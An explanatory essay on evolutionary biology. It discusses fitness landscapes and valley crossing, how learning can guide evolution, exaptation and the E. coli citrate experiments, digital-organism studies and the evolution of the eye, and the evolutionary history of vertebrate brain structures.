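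Sex helps a population climb a slope faster but tends to hold it on a peak. Suppose the mutations for more neurons and for a better blood supply lie on different chromosomes. When an animal with both mates with an ordinary one, it passes them on together only half as often as it would if they were neighbours in the DNA. While the pair is rare, it multiplies by 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525 per generation, so it disappears despite its 5 per cent advantage. It can spread only if recombination, the reshuffling of parental DNA in eggs and sperm, splits fewer than about 5 per cent of pairs per generation. For changes in unrelated genes, even an estimate of one crossing to a higher peak in 100 billion generations is too optimistic.

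Changing conditions can remove the valley for a while. If food becomes plentiful and the first mutation now gives a 1 per cent advantage, a lucky copy can spread through the population in about 1,840 generations. When the old conditions return, adding the second mutation raises fitness from 0.98 to 1.05, while losing the first would raise it by only 2 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which fluctuating conditions helped sexual populations escape local peaks.

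A mutation at a third site may also let a population acquire two mutations that are harmful separately but useful together. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives an example in which A and B are two such mutations and C is a third that is helpful from the start. Once C is present, B becomes helpful, and then A does. When A and B are both present, C becomes harmful and selection removes it. The population has gained both A and B without any step that lowered its fitness. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that such detours bypassed many blocked direct routes in a protein with four varied positions. In the DHFR landscape they mattered little, since direct routes were plentiful. A real genome has billions of sites, and gene duplication adds more, so small laboratory maps probably miss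 many detours.

### When the uphill path is too long

Kaznatcheev's detour takes four steps to reach a design only two letters away. With more sites, there can be detours within detours. If every two additional sites doubled the length of the path, 120 sites would give a path of 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) steps. A population could then climb effectively forever without meeting a valley or reaching a peak.

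Kaznatcheev proves that this can happen even in landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. Every genotype in such a landscape has an uphill path to the peak with fewer steps than there are sites. But natural selection doesn't favour this path over longer ones, so a population that takes helpful mutations at random needs, on average, a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of sites.

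Kaznatcheev (2019) gives an example with just 120 sites. Even if a full set of new mutants appeared every second and the winner took over the population at once, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang. Srivastava and colleagues discuss this example but caution against drawing conclusions about nature from it. Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist outside mathematics or how common they are, and the models greatly simplify evolution.

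The proofs concern the worst case, and some landscapes provably have no very long uphill paths. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, consider sites that have two possible states and interact only in pairs. If the network of interactions contains no loops, no uphill path can be longer than roughly the square of the number of sites. With loops, some paths can be exponentially long even when no site interacts with more than three others. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, also find that on many landscapes the time needed to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even if broad slopes lead towards the target.

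Some evidence is consistent with a very long climb but doesn't prove it. In *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Strimbu (2019) simulated one of the hard landscapes under less artificial assumptions and found signs that it stays hard. Strimbu also cites Richard Lenski's laboratory populations of *E. coli*, which were still evolving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. But gains in such experiments usually shrink as fitness rises, so a population may get most of the benefit without ever reaching its peak.

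### Learning can turn a spike into a slope

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that what animals learn can steer evolution even though their young don't inherit it. Hinton and Nowlan tested this idea on an extreme case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their simulated organisms had networks with 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns was of any use. A network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none, so without learning, selection couldn't favor networks that were closer to the useful pattern.

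Each connection had a gene with three versions, which made it present, absent or open to learning. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, about half the genes were of the open kind. During its life, an organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stopped if it hit on the right pattern. Its fitness was

1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials it had left. An organism born with the right pattern therefore scored 20, and one that never found it scored 1.

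An organism with ten connections correctly fixed and ten open has 1,024 settings to try, a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one and an average fitness of about 8. Correctly fixing an eleventh connection cuts the settings to 512 and raises average fitness to nearly 12, and correctly fixing a twelfth raises it to about 15. Each correct gene now raises fitness by itself, because it shortens the learning. An organism with even one connection wrongly fixed can never succeed, so the wrong versions soon disappeared from the population. Many connections stayed open to learning, since an organism can find the last few in a handful of trials and gains little from inheriting them.

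Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that was nearly impossible without learning. They also made two generous assumptions: that the organism recognises the right pattern when it finds it, and that the same pattern stays right for every generation. Too much learning can also slow evolution, because if every animal can learn a task fully whatever its genes, those with better genes have no advantage. In Keesing and Stork (1990), *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or a great deal.

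### From enzymes to brains

Nobody has measured the fitness landscape of a brain. Doing so would require breeding animals with thousands of combinations of mutations and counting their young in the conditions in which the species evolved. The arithmetic of valley crossing applies to brains as much as to enzymes, but we can't infer from the enzyme studies how many valleys a brain's landscape has.

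There is reason to expect few such peaks where evolution only adjusts a brain. If thousands of sites slightly affect the number of neurons or the timing of growth, a population blocked at one site can usually improve at another. A population of human ancestors could still have stopped improving before reaching a peak if each available improvement gave only a very small advantage, because genetic drift would largely swamp it.

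New arrangements of parts may be much harder to reach. Srivastava and colleagues simulated the evolution of biomorphs, simple branching figures that a computer grows from a short list of inherited numbers. Uphill paths to a chosen figure were common, but very few populations reached it. On average, 68 per cent of the climbs ended on a local peak and the other 32 per cent were still moving after a million steps. Biomorphs are a toy model, but they grow by rules, as brains do, and their landscape was much harder to navigate than DHFR's. Good results for one enzyme are therefore weak evidence that evolution could easily have reorganised a brain.

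An animal's apparent flaws don't settle whether its species is stuck at a local optimum or still adapting. Kaznatcheev lists the human appendix, goose bumps and wisdom teeth as features that a better-adapted body might lack, and concedes that they could be signs of either. An apparent flaw in the brain is just as ambiguous, and it may also have a benefit that nobody has noticed.

The difficulty of the search may still have affected what kind of mind evolved. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories in which thinking is easy because evolution has equipped the mind with suitable shortcuts or specialised modules. No method, including evolution, can reliably find the right shortcuts or modules in a reasonable time for every possible environment. Selecting for a general ability to solve problems is more tractable, because individuals then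 do most of the work during their lifetimes. This too is a worst-case result, and the environments of human ancestors may have been far easier.

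## How do new abilities grow out of old ones?

A population that can't cross a fitness valley to a distant design can often gain a new ability by putting existing parts to another use. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, François Jacob (1977) contrasts an engineer, who plans a product and orders the right materials, with a tinkerer, who uses whatever is at hand, such as a broken chair to make a radio cabinet. In the same way, evolution made wings from legs and part of the ear from a piece of jaw.

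Lungs are one of his examples. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with little oxygen, so they swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger surface there absorbed more, so each small enlargement was useful, and over many generations pouches of the gullet grew into lungs.

### Present use and origin

Gullet tissue that absorbs oxygen is an exaptation, a term Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced in *Exaptation*. They reserve "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its present role. An exaptation also raises fitness now, but selection built it for another role, or it arose as a by-product with no role. As an example of a by-product, they cite Darwin's discussion of the unfused skull bones of young mammals, which help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have unfused skulls too, though they only have to break out of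 an egg. Darwin concluded that the unfused bones result from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

A feature's current use is therefore weak evidence of why it evolved. Gould and Vrba apply this to the human brain. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, denied that it had produced the brain. Selection can favor only what is immediately useful, and Wallace believed that people in what he called savage societies had mental powers equal to those of Europeans but left most of them unused. Darwin saw that this argument was mistaken. The brain's structure is so intricate that, having evolved for one set of tasks, it can perform many others.

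Gould and Vrba claim that most of what the brain now does for human survival is exaptation. They don't measure this, and the proportion depends on how we divide up the tasks. For example, reading is only a few thousand years old, but it relies on the far older ability to tell shapes apart. Selection also keeps modifying a part after its use changes, so most complex features are partly exaptations and partly adaptations.

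### Three ways to reuse a part

A structure that evolved for one function can later serve another. Feathers are the usual example. Gould and Vrba describe, but don't endorse, a scenario in which feathers first kept small running dinosaurs warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and the feathered arm became a wing only later. The black heron now also uses its wings to shade shallow water so it can see fish, although its wings seem no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way.

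The scenario answers the biologist St George Mivart's 1871 objection to Darwin that the first stages of a useful structure would be useless. Five per cent of a wing is too little to fly with, but it may still keep an animal warm. Gould and Vrba wrote that a feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not evolve for flight. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. These were relatives of the first birds but not proven ancestors, and it is still uncertain whether their feathers first served for warmth, display or something else.

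A part that takes on a new job may do its old job worse. A copying error that duplicates a gene can avoid this problem, because one copy can keep making the old protein while the other changes. For example, the enzyme lysozyme, found in mucus, egg white and most other bodily secretions, kills bacteria by dissolving their cell walls. Its sequence is very similar to that of alpha-lactalbumin, a milk protein that is not an enzyme. Alpha-lactalbumin attaches to a protein that the liver and other organs use to make a different compound, and switches that protein to making milk sugar. Gould and Vrba report that an ancestor of mammals probably had a spare copy of the lysozyme gene, which mutations turned into the gene for alpha-lactalbumin.

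Jacob thought that almost all new proteins must have arisen by altering old ones, because a random chain of amino acids has practically no chance of working. This was slightly too strong, since biologists have found genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for no protein. Duplication is an unreliable source of new genes, because mutations ruin the spare copy more often than they improve it.

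A duplicated stretch of DNA has to spread by drift, or because more of the same protein helps immediately, or because some stretches of DNA insert extra copies of themselves into the genome. Gould and Vrba reject the suggestion that genomes contain spare copies for the sake of future evolution.

**New regulation of an old gene.** A gene's effect depends on when and where cells use it, as well as on the protein it encodes. Jacob argued that vertebrates differ mainly in this regulation. They all consist of at most about 200 types of cell, and they differ in the number, arrangement and timing of those cells. The mutation that gives cortical progenitors a sixth doubling would be a regulatory change, because it adds cells without adding a new type. The best-documented case comes from bacteria in a laboratory.

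### An old gene under a new switch

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). Every day the laboratory moves a sample of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria live on a little glucose. The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but switches the gene on only when oxygen is absent.

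After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to grow on citrate. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found the cause by sequencing 29 bacteria from different dates. A copying error had duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing the gene *citT* and placed the second copy next to the promoter of a neighbouring gene. A promoter is DNA that switches a gene on, and this one works when oxygen is present. The error did not change the protein that *citT* encodes.

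Blount and colleagues put the new arrangement into a bacterium that could not use citrate, taken from the same population. The bacterium gained the ability, but only a weak form of it. It took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, while the experiment transfers cells to fresh medium every 24 hours. Its advantage over its parent was 1 per cent. Later mutations strengthened the trait. Some made more copies of the arrangement, and another let the cells take back succinate, a nutrient that the carrier protein expels in exchange for citrate. By 33,000 generations the citrate users were taking over and the population had grown several-fold.

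The other eleven populations had the same gene and the same citrate, so either this one was merely lucky or its earlier history had prepared it. To find out, the laboratory restarted evolution from samples it had frozen at different dates. If the bacteria needed only one rare mutation, samples from any date should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. Of the 270 bacteria tested, 13 gave rise to citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. In the original strain, the trait appeared less than 3.6 times in 10 trillion cell divisions, making it at least 600 times rarer than a change to one particular letter of DNA. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made the trait easier to reach. When they gave many copies of the new arrangement to different bacteria, the original strain grew poorly on citrate, while a late one grew well.

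Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, dispute that history mattered. They grew *E. coli* either on citrate alone or on citrate with a little glucose or glycerol, transferring the latter cultures once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations, but none from bacteria without the *citT* gene. The four they sequenced had the same kind of duplication and new switch as Lenski's. Six of the 46 came from the strain Lenski started with, after nine weekly rounds of about six generations each. They concluded that the trait was rare in the long-term experiment because of the conditions there.

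Two of them, Minnich and Hovde, have since added a genetic argument in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). Lenski's strain has a broken sensor for succinate, so it needs a further mutation to take succinate back in. Another common laboratory strain, K-12, does not. They estimate that about one cell in 10¹⁴ would get both mutations, and that 33,000 generations produced roughly that many cells. They predict that with K-12 all twelve populations would probably have succeeded quickly. But luck alone doesn't explain why only late samples succeeded in the replays.

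According to Minnich and Hovde, Lenski and others reply that results from these other conditions are irrelevant to the long-term experiment. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that a population could gain the trait only if it kept the potential to evolve it until competition had weakened. Early in the experiment, other mutations brought much larger gains. In bacteria that reproduce without sex, a line with a 1 per cent advantage disappears when a rival line has a larger one. No other population has evolved the trait in the years since.

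Both results can be right. When *E. coli* have a week to grow, even a weak early ability to use citrate brings in food, so they can evolve to use it without special earlier mutations. In Lenski's flasks, the same weak ability brought in almost nothing, and the earlier mutations made a difference.

### What happens without useful intermediate stages

Bacteria needed only a few mutations to use citrate. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied an ability that needs many more. The experiments used small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each run began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves.

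A program received more processing time if it performed a logic function on two strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32. Eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16, depending on their difficulty.

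EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where simpler functions were also rewarded. It evolved in none of another 50 where only EQU was rewarded, although these populations produced more variants (an average of 21.5 million, against 12.2 million). No single simpler function was essential. When Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of them at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

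The simpler functions helped because selection preserved their instructions, which EQU could then use. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation. But EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Looking only at the last mutation would make this complex ability seem to have appeared at once.

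Of the 111 changes that led to EQU in this population, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful changes lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent and probably spread because helpful mutations soon arose in the same programs. These programs reproduce without sex, so they pass on good and bad mutations together.

One harmful mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, the program lost EQU, so the second mutation produced EQU only in combination with the first. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before it was both harmful and necessary.

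This evolutionary path crossed a fitness valley, which was much easier here than it would be in animals. The programs made 0.0025 errors per instruction copied, 250,000 times the rate per letter of DNA in the earlier calculation for animals. A line with a harmful mutation therefore had a fair chance of gaining the second mutation before it died out, and because the programs reproduced asexually, sex could not separate the two.

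Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate stages. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages, and that the complex function never evolved without them. The reply is fair, but the researchers chose the rewards. The experiment shows what selection can do when simpler abilities are rewarded and contribute parts to harder ones. It doesn't show whether such a series exists in nature for a particular ability.

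### A smooth path to an eye

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger tried to describe the whole series of steps for the eye in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They start with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades some cells from light on one side, so the animal can tell roughly where light comes from. A deeper pit with a narrower opening gives a sharper image but lets in less light. At that point, a slight increase in the density of the transparent material begins to focus the light, and further increases turn the material into a lens like that of a fish.

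Nilsson and Pelger divided this sequence into 1,829 changes of 1 per cent in some length, width or protein density, each of which lets the eye pick up more detail. Together, these changes amount to a factor of 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million.

To turn this into time, they assumed that a measurement varies by 1 per cent around its average, that half of this variation is heritable, and that selection is weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The average then changes by 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005 per cent, per generation. The number of generations, n, must satisfy

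1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹,

which gives n ≈ 364,000. For small sea animals that breed once a year, this is less than half a million years.

The estimate assumes weak selection and has the changes happen one after another, though many could happen together. Both assumptions lengthen the estimated time. Others shorten it: light-sensitive cells already exist at the start, suitable variation never runs out, and sharper vision always means more offspring. The model also leaves out the nerves and brain needed to use the image. Nilsson and Pelger chose the path themselves so that every step would be an improvement. They showed that a short path of successive improvements exists, which answers the claim that half an eye is useless, but a real population might have taken a different path or stopped early. Nobody has described a comparable series of steps for human intelligence.

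### Why old parts become hard to change

Reuse makes an old part harder to change, because other parts come to depend on it. Suppose an instruction in one of the digital organisms serves only a simple function that doubles the program's speed. A mutation that destroys the instruction halves the speed. If EQU later comes to use the same instruction, the same mutation cuts the speed by a factor of 2 × 32 = 64. Selection then removes almost any program in which that instruction is altered, including programs on the way to a better arrangement.

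The recurrent laryngeal nerve shows the same thing in the body. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it first runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery leaving the heart, and climbs back up. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish runs directly to the gills, passing behind one of the gill arteries. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down into the chest, and the nerve lengthened because it was still looped behind one of those arteries.

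Each slight lengthening of the neck needed only a slightly longer nerve. A direct route couldn't be reached by such gradual changes, because a nerve passes either in front of an artery or behind it, with no position in between. The artery is already in place when the nerve grows towards the voice box in the early embryo, and the animal can't do without that artery. Biologists call this a developmental constraint, meaning that the way an organism grows limits which variants can arise.

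A rare human variant supports this explanation. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery that the right-hand nerve normally loops around develops in a different place. The nerve then runs straight to the voice box and works normally. So a direct route can work, but the usual arrangement of the arteries prevents it.

### Does reuse make the results bad?

There is strong evidence that most adaptations modify existing parts. Jacob points out that organisms from bacteria to humans use nearly the same chemical machinery, and that proteins with different functions often share long stretches of sequence. In the citrate and digital experiments, researchers could trace how existing parts were reused, mutation by mutation.

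This doesn't mean the results are bad. To show that they are, we would have to compare an evolved part with the best part that could be designed from scratch for the same job, and such comparisons are rare. In a rough comparison using the digital organisms, the evolved programs needed a median of 28 instructions to perform EQU, while the hand-written program needed 19. But the hand-written program can't copy itself or do anything else, and many of the evolved instructions did several jobs, so the extra instructions are not all waste.

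The citrate users provide better evidence of a lasting cost. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource* describes descendants that evolved with citrate as their only food. They adapted quickly, but many of their cells appeared to be dying, which suggests that the rest of their physiology was still poorly suited to citrate. A few thousand generations may have been too few to correct this.

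Octopuses and vertebrates have similarly good eyes despite their different evolutionary histories. The light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate, yet Jacob notes that the two eyes work in almost exactly the same way. A visible trace of history therefore need not make an organ work much worse. Serious flaws also need not come from reusing old parts. Jacob cites an estimate that half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, often because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes, but he doesn't show that this imperfection results from such reuse.

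His most ambitious example is the human brain. He thought that the neocortex had come to handle thinking without fully controlling the older emotional centres, and he compared the result to a horse cart with a jet engine. The comparison is only as reliable as the account it depends on, in which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean described the brain as new structures added on top of old ones.

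## Which older structures does the human brain build on?

MacLean's triune brain theory divides the human brain into three parts that evolved one after another. The basal ganglia and brainstem, which he thought humans share with reptiles, control movement and basic bodily functions. In his account, early mammals added the limbic system for emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex for reasoning and language. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his comparison of the three parts to linked computers, each with its own intelligence and memory. According to McGill University's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularize the idea.

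Specialists in brain evolution rejected the triune brain theory long ago, as Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) point out in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, but many psychology textbooks still teach it. Reptiles also have counterparts of the limbic system and the neocortex, which differ from the mammalian ones in size and proportion (*Art therapy and neuroscience*). Mammals didn't descend from modern reptiles. The two lines separated about 300 million years ago, and brains have changed in both since.

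Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reconstructs a different history, in which each new ability extends a circuit that already controlled some behaviour. Brains rarely fossilise, so the evidence comes mostly from living animals. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* traces an ability to a particular ancestor if varied descendants of that ancestor share the ability and an inherited mechanism for it, while more distant relatives lack the ability or use a different mechanism. Cisek expects some details of his sequence to be wrong, and his proposals about each part's original function are less certain than the anatomy.

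### Neurons and the first choices

The first neurons appeared roughly 750 to 800 million years ago in the outer cell layer of small sea animals. In some of these early cells, a touch on the outer end made the inner end contract and pull the body away. Later, some cells specialised in sensing, some in contracting and others in carrying signals between them. Many neurons pass signals through synapses, junctions where one cell releases a chemical that affects the next. Synapses first helped coordinate contractions, and human memory now depends on changes in their strength.

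A hungry animal should stay where it is if there is food around it and move on if there isn't. The chemical dopamine helps to control this choice in roundworms, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates. Eating raises dopamine, which keeps the animal searching nearby. When dopamine falls, the animal travels further. Cisek follows an earlier proposal that this was dopamine's original role, long before it became involved in learning from rewards.

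In the ancestors of vertebrates, the nervous system folded into a tube along the back. The closest living model of these ancestors is amphioxus, a small fish-like animal without a backbone. The front of its tube corresponds roughly to our hypothalamus, which still regulates hunger and sleep. The rest, which amphioxus uses for swimming, corresponds roughly to our hindbrain and spinal cord. Between the two parts is a small escape circuit. When a shadow falls on a patch of light-sensitive cells at the front, the animal swims away until the shadow is gone.

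### The vertebrate plan

Around 540 million years ago, as predators became more dangerous, the light-sensitive patch split in two, and the halves moved to the sides of the head and became eyes. The escape circuit grew into the tectum, a region of the midbrain with a map of the space around the animal. A shadow on the left eye excites the right side of the tectum, which activates swimming centres on the right, so the animal turns right and escapes. A later circuit sends its output back across to the left, which turns the animal towards what it sees and lets it chase prey.

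Fleeing and chasing require different ways of choosing a direction. An animal fleeing from two predators can get away from both by swimming in the average of the two escape directions, but an animal chasing two pieces of food will miss both if it swims towards the point midway between them. In the approach circuit, cells that respond to one target therefore inhibit those that respond to others until only the cells for one target remain active. Researchers have found this kind of inhibition in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago.

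Humans still have the tectum, which anatomists call the superior colliculus in mammals. It helps turn the eyes and head towards things and contributes to attention. It also keeps its old defensive role, at least in other primates. Macaques cower, flee or threaten when researchers activate its deeper layers with a drug.

At the front of the tube, a region that guided the search for food by smell grew into the two main parts of the forebrain, an outer pallium and an inner subpallium. The inner edge of the pallium became the hippocampus. It first helped animals find their way to richer feeding grounds, and people now also use it to remember events. Cisek suggests that this wider use could have begun with animals that kept learning the layout of their surroundings when they weren't hungry, gaining knowledge they could later use for other purposes.

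The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, probably began by cancelling out sensations caused by the animal's own movements. To do this well, it had to predict those sensations. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, adds that the parts of the cerebellum connected to the prefrontal cortex, a region used in planning, have grown especially large in our recent ancestry. The same kind of prediction may now help people predict the results of actions they have not yet taken.

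### Choosing actions and learning from rewards

The subpallium became the basal ganglia, which select between kinds of behaviour. Their output cells normally inhibit the tectum and other movement centres. Cells in the striatum, the input region, release one action by inhibiting the output cells that block it, while the other actions stay blocked.

Learning from rewards changes which action the striatum releases. When a fish approaches a smell and finds food, for example, a short burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that led to the approach, so the same smell triggers the approach more easily next time. Dopamine took on this role in addition to its older one of signalling how well an animal was eating.

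*The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022) reports that lampreys and mammals have the same types of striatal cell, with the same dopamine receptors, and practically identical connections to and from the cells that supply dopamine. The main difference is that mammals have far more neurons. The two lines are unlikely to have evolved so many matching details independently, so this arrangement probably dates back at least to their common ancestor.

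According to Cisek, early mammals added an output from the basal ganglia to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. This formed loops that let the basal ganglia select activity in the cortex as well as movements controlled by the midbrain. In humans, some of these loops pass through the prefrontal cortex, so the basal ganglia probably also help select goals and what to keep in mind. The loops may be less new than Cisek suggests, because Suryanarayana and colleagues report that the lamprey's basal ganglia already send copies of their output to the thalamus.

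### From pallium to neocortex

When vertebrates moved onto land, they could see much farther. *Neuroscience needs evolution* cites an estimate that the volume of space they could sense grew a millionfold. Distant landmarks made longer journeys easier, and the dorsal pallium, the part of the pallium next to the future hippocampus, received more visual information. The dorsal pallium later became the neocortex in mammals.

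Cisek proposes that it first detected what an animal could do in a place, such as hide in a gap. It could then trigger the tectum, which would steer the movement. In turtles, the corresponding region lacks a detailed map of what the eye sees, but its cells respond to movement and edges, as the proposal requires. Cisek also predicts that signs of danger make the cells that detect hiding places more active, but nobody has tested this.

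Early mammals became active at night, relied less on vision and explored by smell and touch. Their whiskers and hair gave the dorsal pallium much more information about nearby objects, and the region expanded into the neocortex. Fibres from the thalamus run across the surface of the dorsal pallium in reptiles, but in mammals they enter from below and supply columns of cells, so more columns can form without much extra wiring. A mutation like the sixth doubling of progenitor cells would add to a structure that already worked at many sizes. People now use the neocortex for language, mathematics and planning, as well as for perception and movement.

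Recent studies of gene activity in single cells make it possible to compare brain regions that look very different. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, but the part of the cortex that processes smell has only three, like the cortex of reptiles and amphibians. In a study that set out to explain this difference (Carney Institute for Brain Science, 2025), Zeppilli and colleagues (2025) found that neurons from the smell cortex of mice resemble cortical neurons of turtles, lizards and salamanders more than they resemble neurons of the mouse neocortex. The smell cortex therefore seems to have kept more of its ancestral character than the neocortex has.

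*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* also reports that forebrain cell types are deeply conserved across vertebrates, even where the anatomy differs greatly. But *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a continuing dispute over how many basic divisions the pallium has and how to match them between species. Similar gene activity suggests a shared origin, but cells can also evolve to use the same genes because they do similar work.

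### Eyes and hands in the trees

Early primates, which lived among thin branches about 70 million years ago, had forward-facing eyes and grasping hands and feet. The regions of their cortex that linked touch and vision to movement expanded into a set of maps for actions such as reaching, grasping, climbing and bringing food to the mouth. Electrical stimulation of matching regions produces such actions in both macaques and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates only distantly related to macaques. The basic arrangement therefore probably dates from the first primates.

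Separate control of the fingers probably came later. *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex* found very few sites in the galago cortex where stimulation moved the digits alone. The first primates probably grasped with all their fingers together. In later primates, the cortex gained more direct control over the muscles. *A robust role for motor cortex* suggests that this control helped them cope with unpredictable branches but required a long period of practice. A human child takes years to refine walking and grasping, which many other mammals can do almost from birth. People now use the same control for writing and making tools.

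Monkeys and apes also have a fovea, a small area of the retina with sharp vision. A monkey can compare several fruits by eye from a safe distance, whereas an early mammal had to go up to possible food and sniff it. Prefrontal cortex expanded in the first primates and again in monkeys about 45 million years ago. Cisek thinks these changes turned physical searching into searching by eye, and later into weighing up actions that were not yet possible. For example, a monkey can pull a branch closer to bring a fruit within reach. This is a plausible path towards deliberate thought, but the evidence for the brain regions involved is much stronger than the evidence that they evolved for these reasons.

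### The old parts changed too

Older structures have also grown, shrunk or reorganised. The tectum shrank in early mammals when they became nocturnal, and the cerebellum later expanded along with the neocortex. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* found that the human brainstem, supposedly part of the reptilian brain, contains clusters of neurons that researchers have not seen in other species.

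The red nucleus is a midbrain structure that helps control movement. *Red nucleus structure and function* reports that the part sending signals down the spinal cord is well developed in macaques and baboons and smaller in gibbons and chimpanzees, while the part exchanging signals with the cerebellum and cortex has grown. The review links these changes to upright posture and skilled hands, but a comparison of so few species can't establish the cause.

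The cortex and the older brain regions changed together, and signals pass between them in both directions. Jacob's comparison of the human brain to a horse cart with a jet engine is therefore historically mistaken, because it assumes that a new cortex was added to an unchanged older brain. Human emotions may still be hard to control, but for some other reason.

### Can one part of the brain evolve alone?

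*Brain structure evolution in a basal vertebrate clade* explains that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection might be expected to enlarge only the parts a species needs. Biologists call this mosaic evolution. In concerted evolution, the parts enlarge together because they share a developmental programme.

In *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Finlay and Darlington (1995) argued for concerted evolution, in which brain parts change size together. They compared the sizes of brain parts in 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals such as shrews. A single factor, closely related to total brain size, accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation, with the olfactory system as the main exception. They also found that parts whose neurons form late in development, above all the neocortex, become disproportionately large in big brains.

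Lengthening the schedule of brain development could enlarge late-developing parts more than early ones. Suppose the progenitor cells of an early part double five times and those of a late part ten times. A mutation that lengthens the whole schedule by a fifth gives the early part one extra doubling and the late part two, so the early part becomes twice as large and the late part four times as large. *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution* (Willemet, 2020) describes the hypothesis that selection for the function of one part would then change the whole brain in this fixed pattern. A large neocortex could be partly a by-product of selection for something else, and become useful for thinking later.

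Barton and Harvey (2000) found in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals* that, for a given size of the rest of the brain, the neocortex is about five times as large in primates as in insect-eating mammals. They also found that strongly connected parts of the brain changed size together, independently of the other parts. This suggests that selection can enlarge a system of connected parts without enlarging the whole brain.

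The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because brain size varies about ten-thousandfold from shrews to humans. Suppose the size of one brain part has a standard deviation of 1 across species on a logarithmic scale where each unit is a factor of ten. If species typically differ from the predicted size by a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 on this scale, only 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the variation remains unexplained. Brain size can therefore predict 96 per cent of the variation and still leave room for differences that matter a great deal to the animal. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* quotes the neuroscientist Georg Striedter as similarly concluding that concerted evolution holds most of the time, since most differences between species are within a factor of two or three of the prediction. He expected mosaic changes to be more common between distantly related groups.

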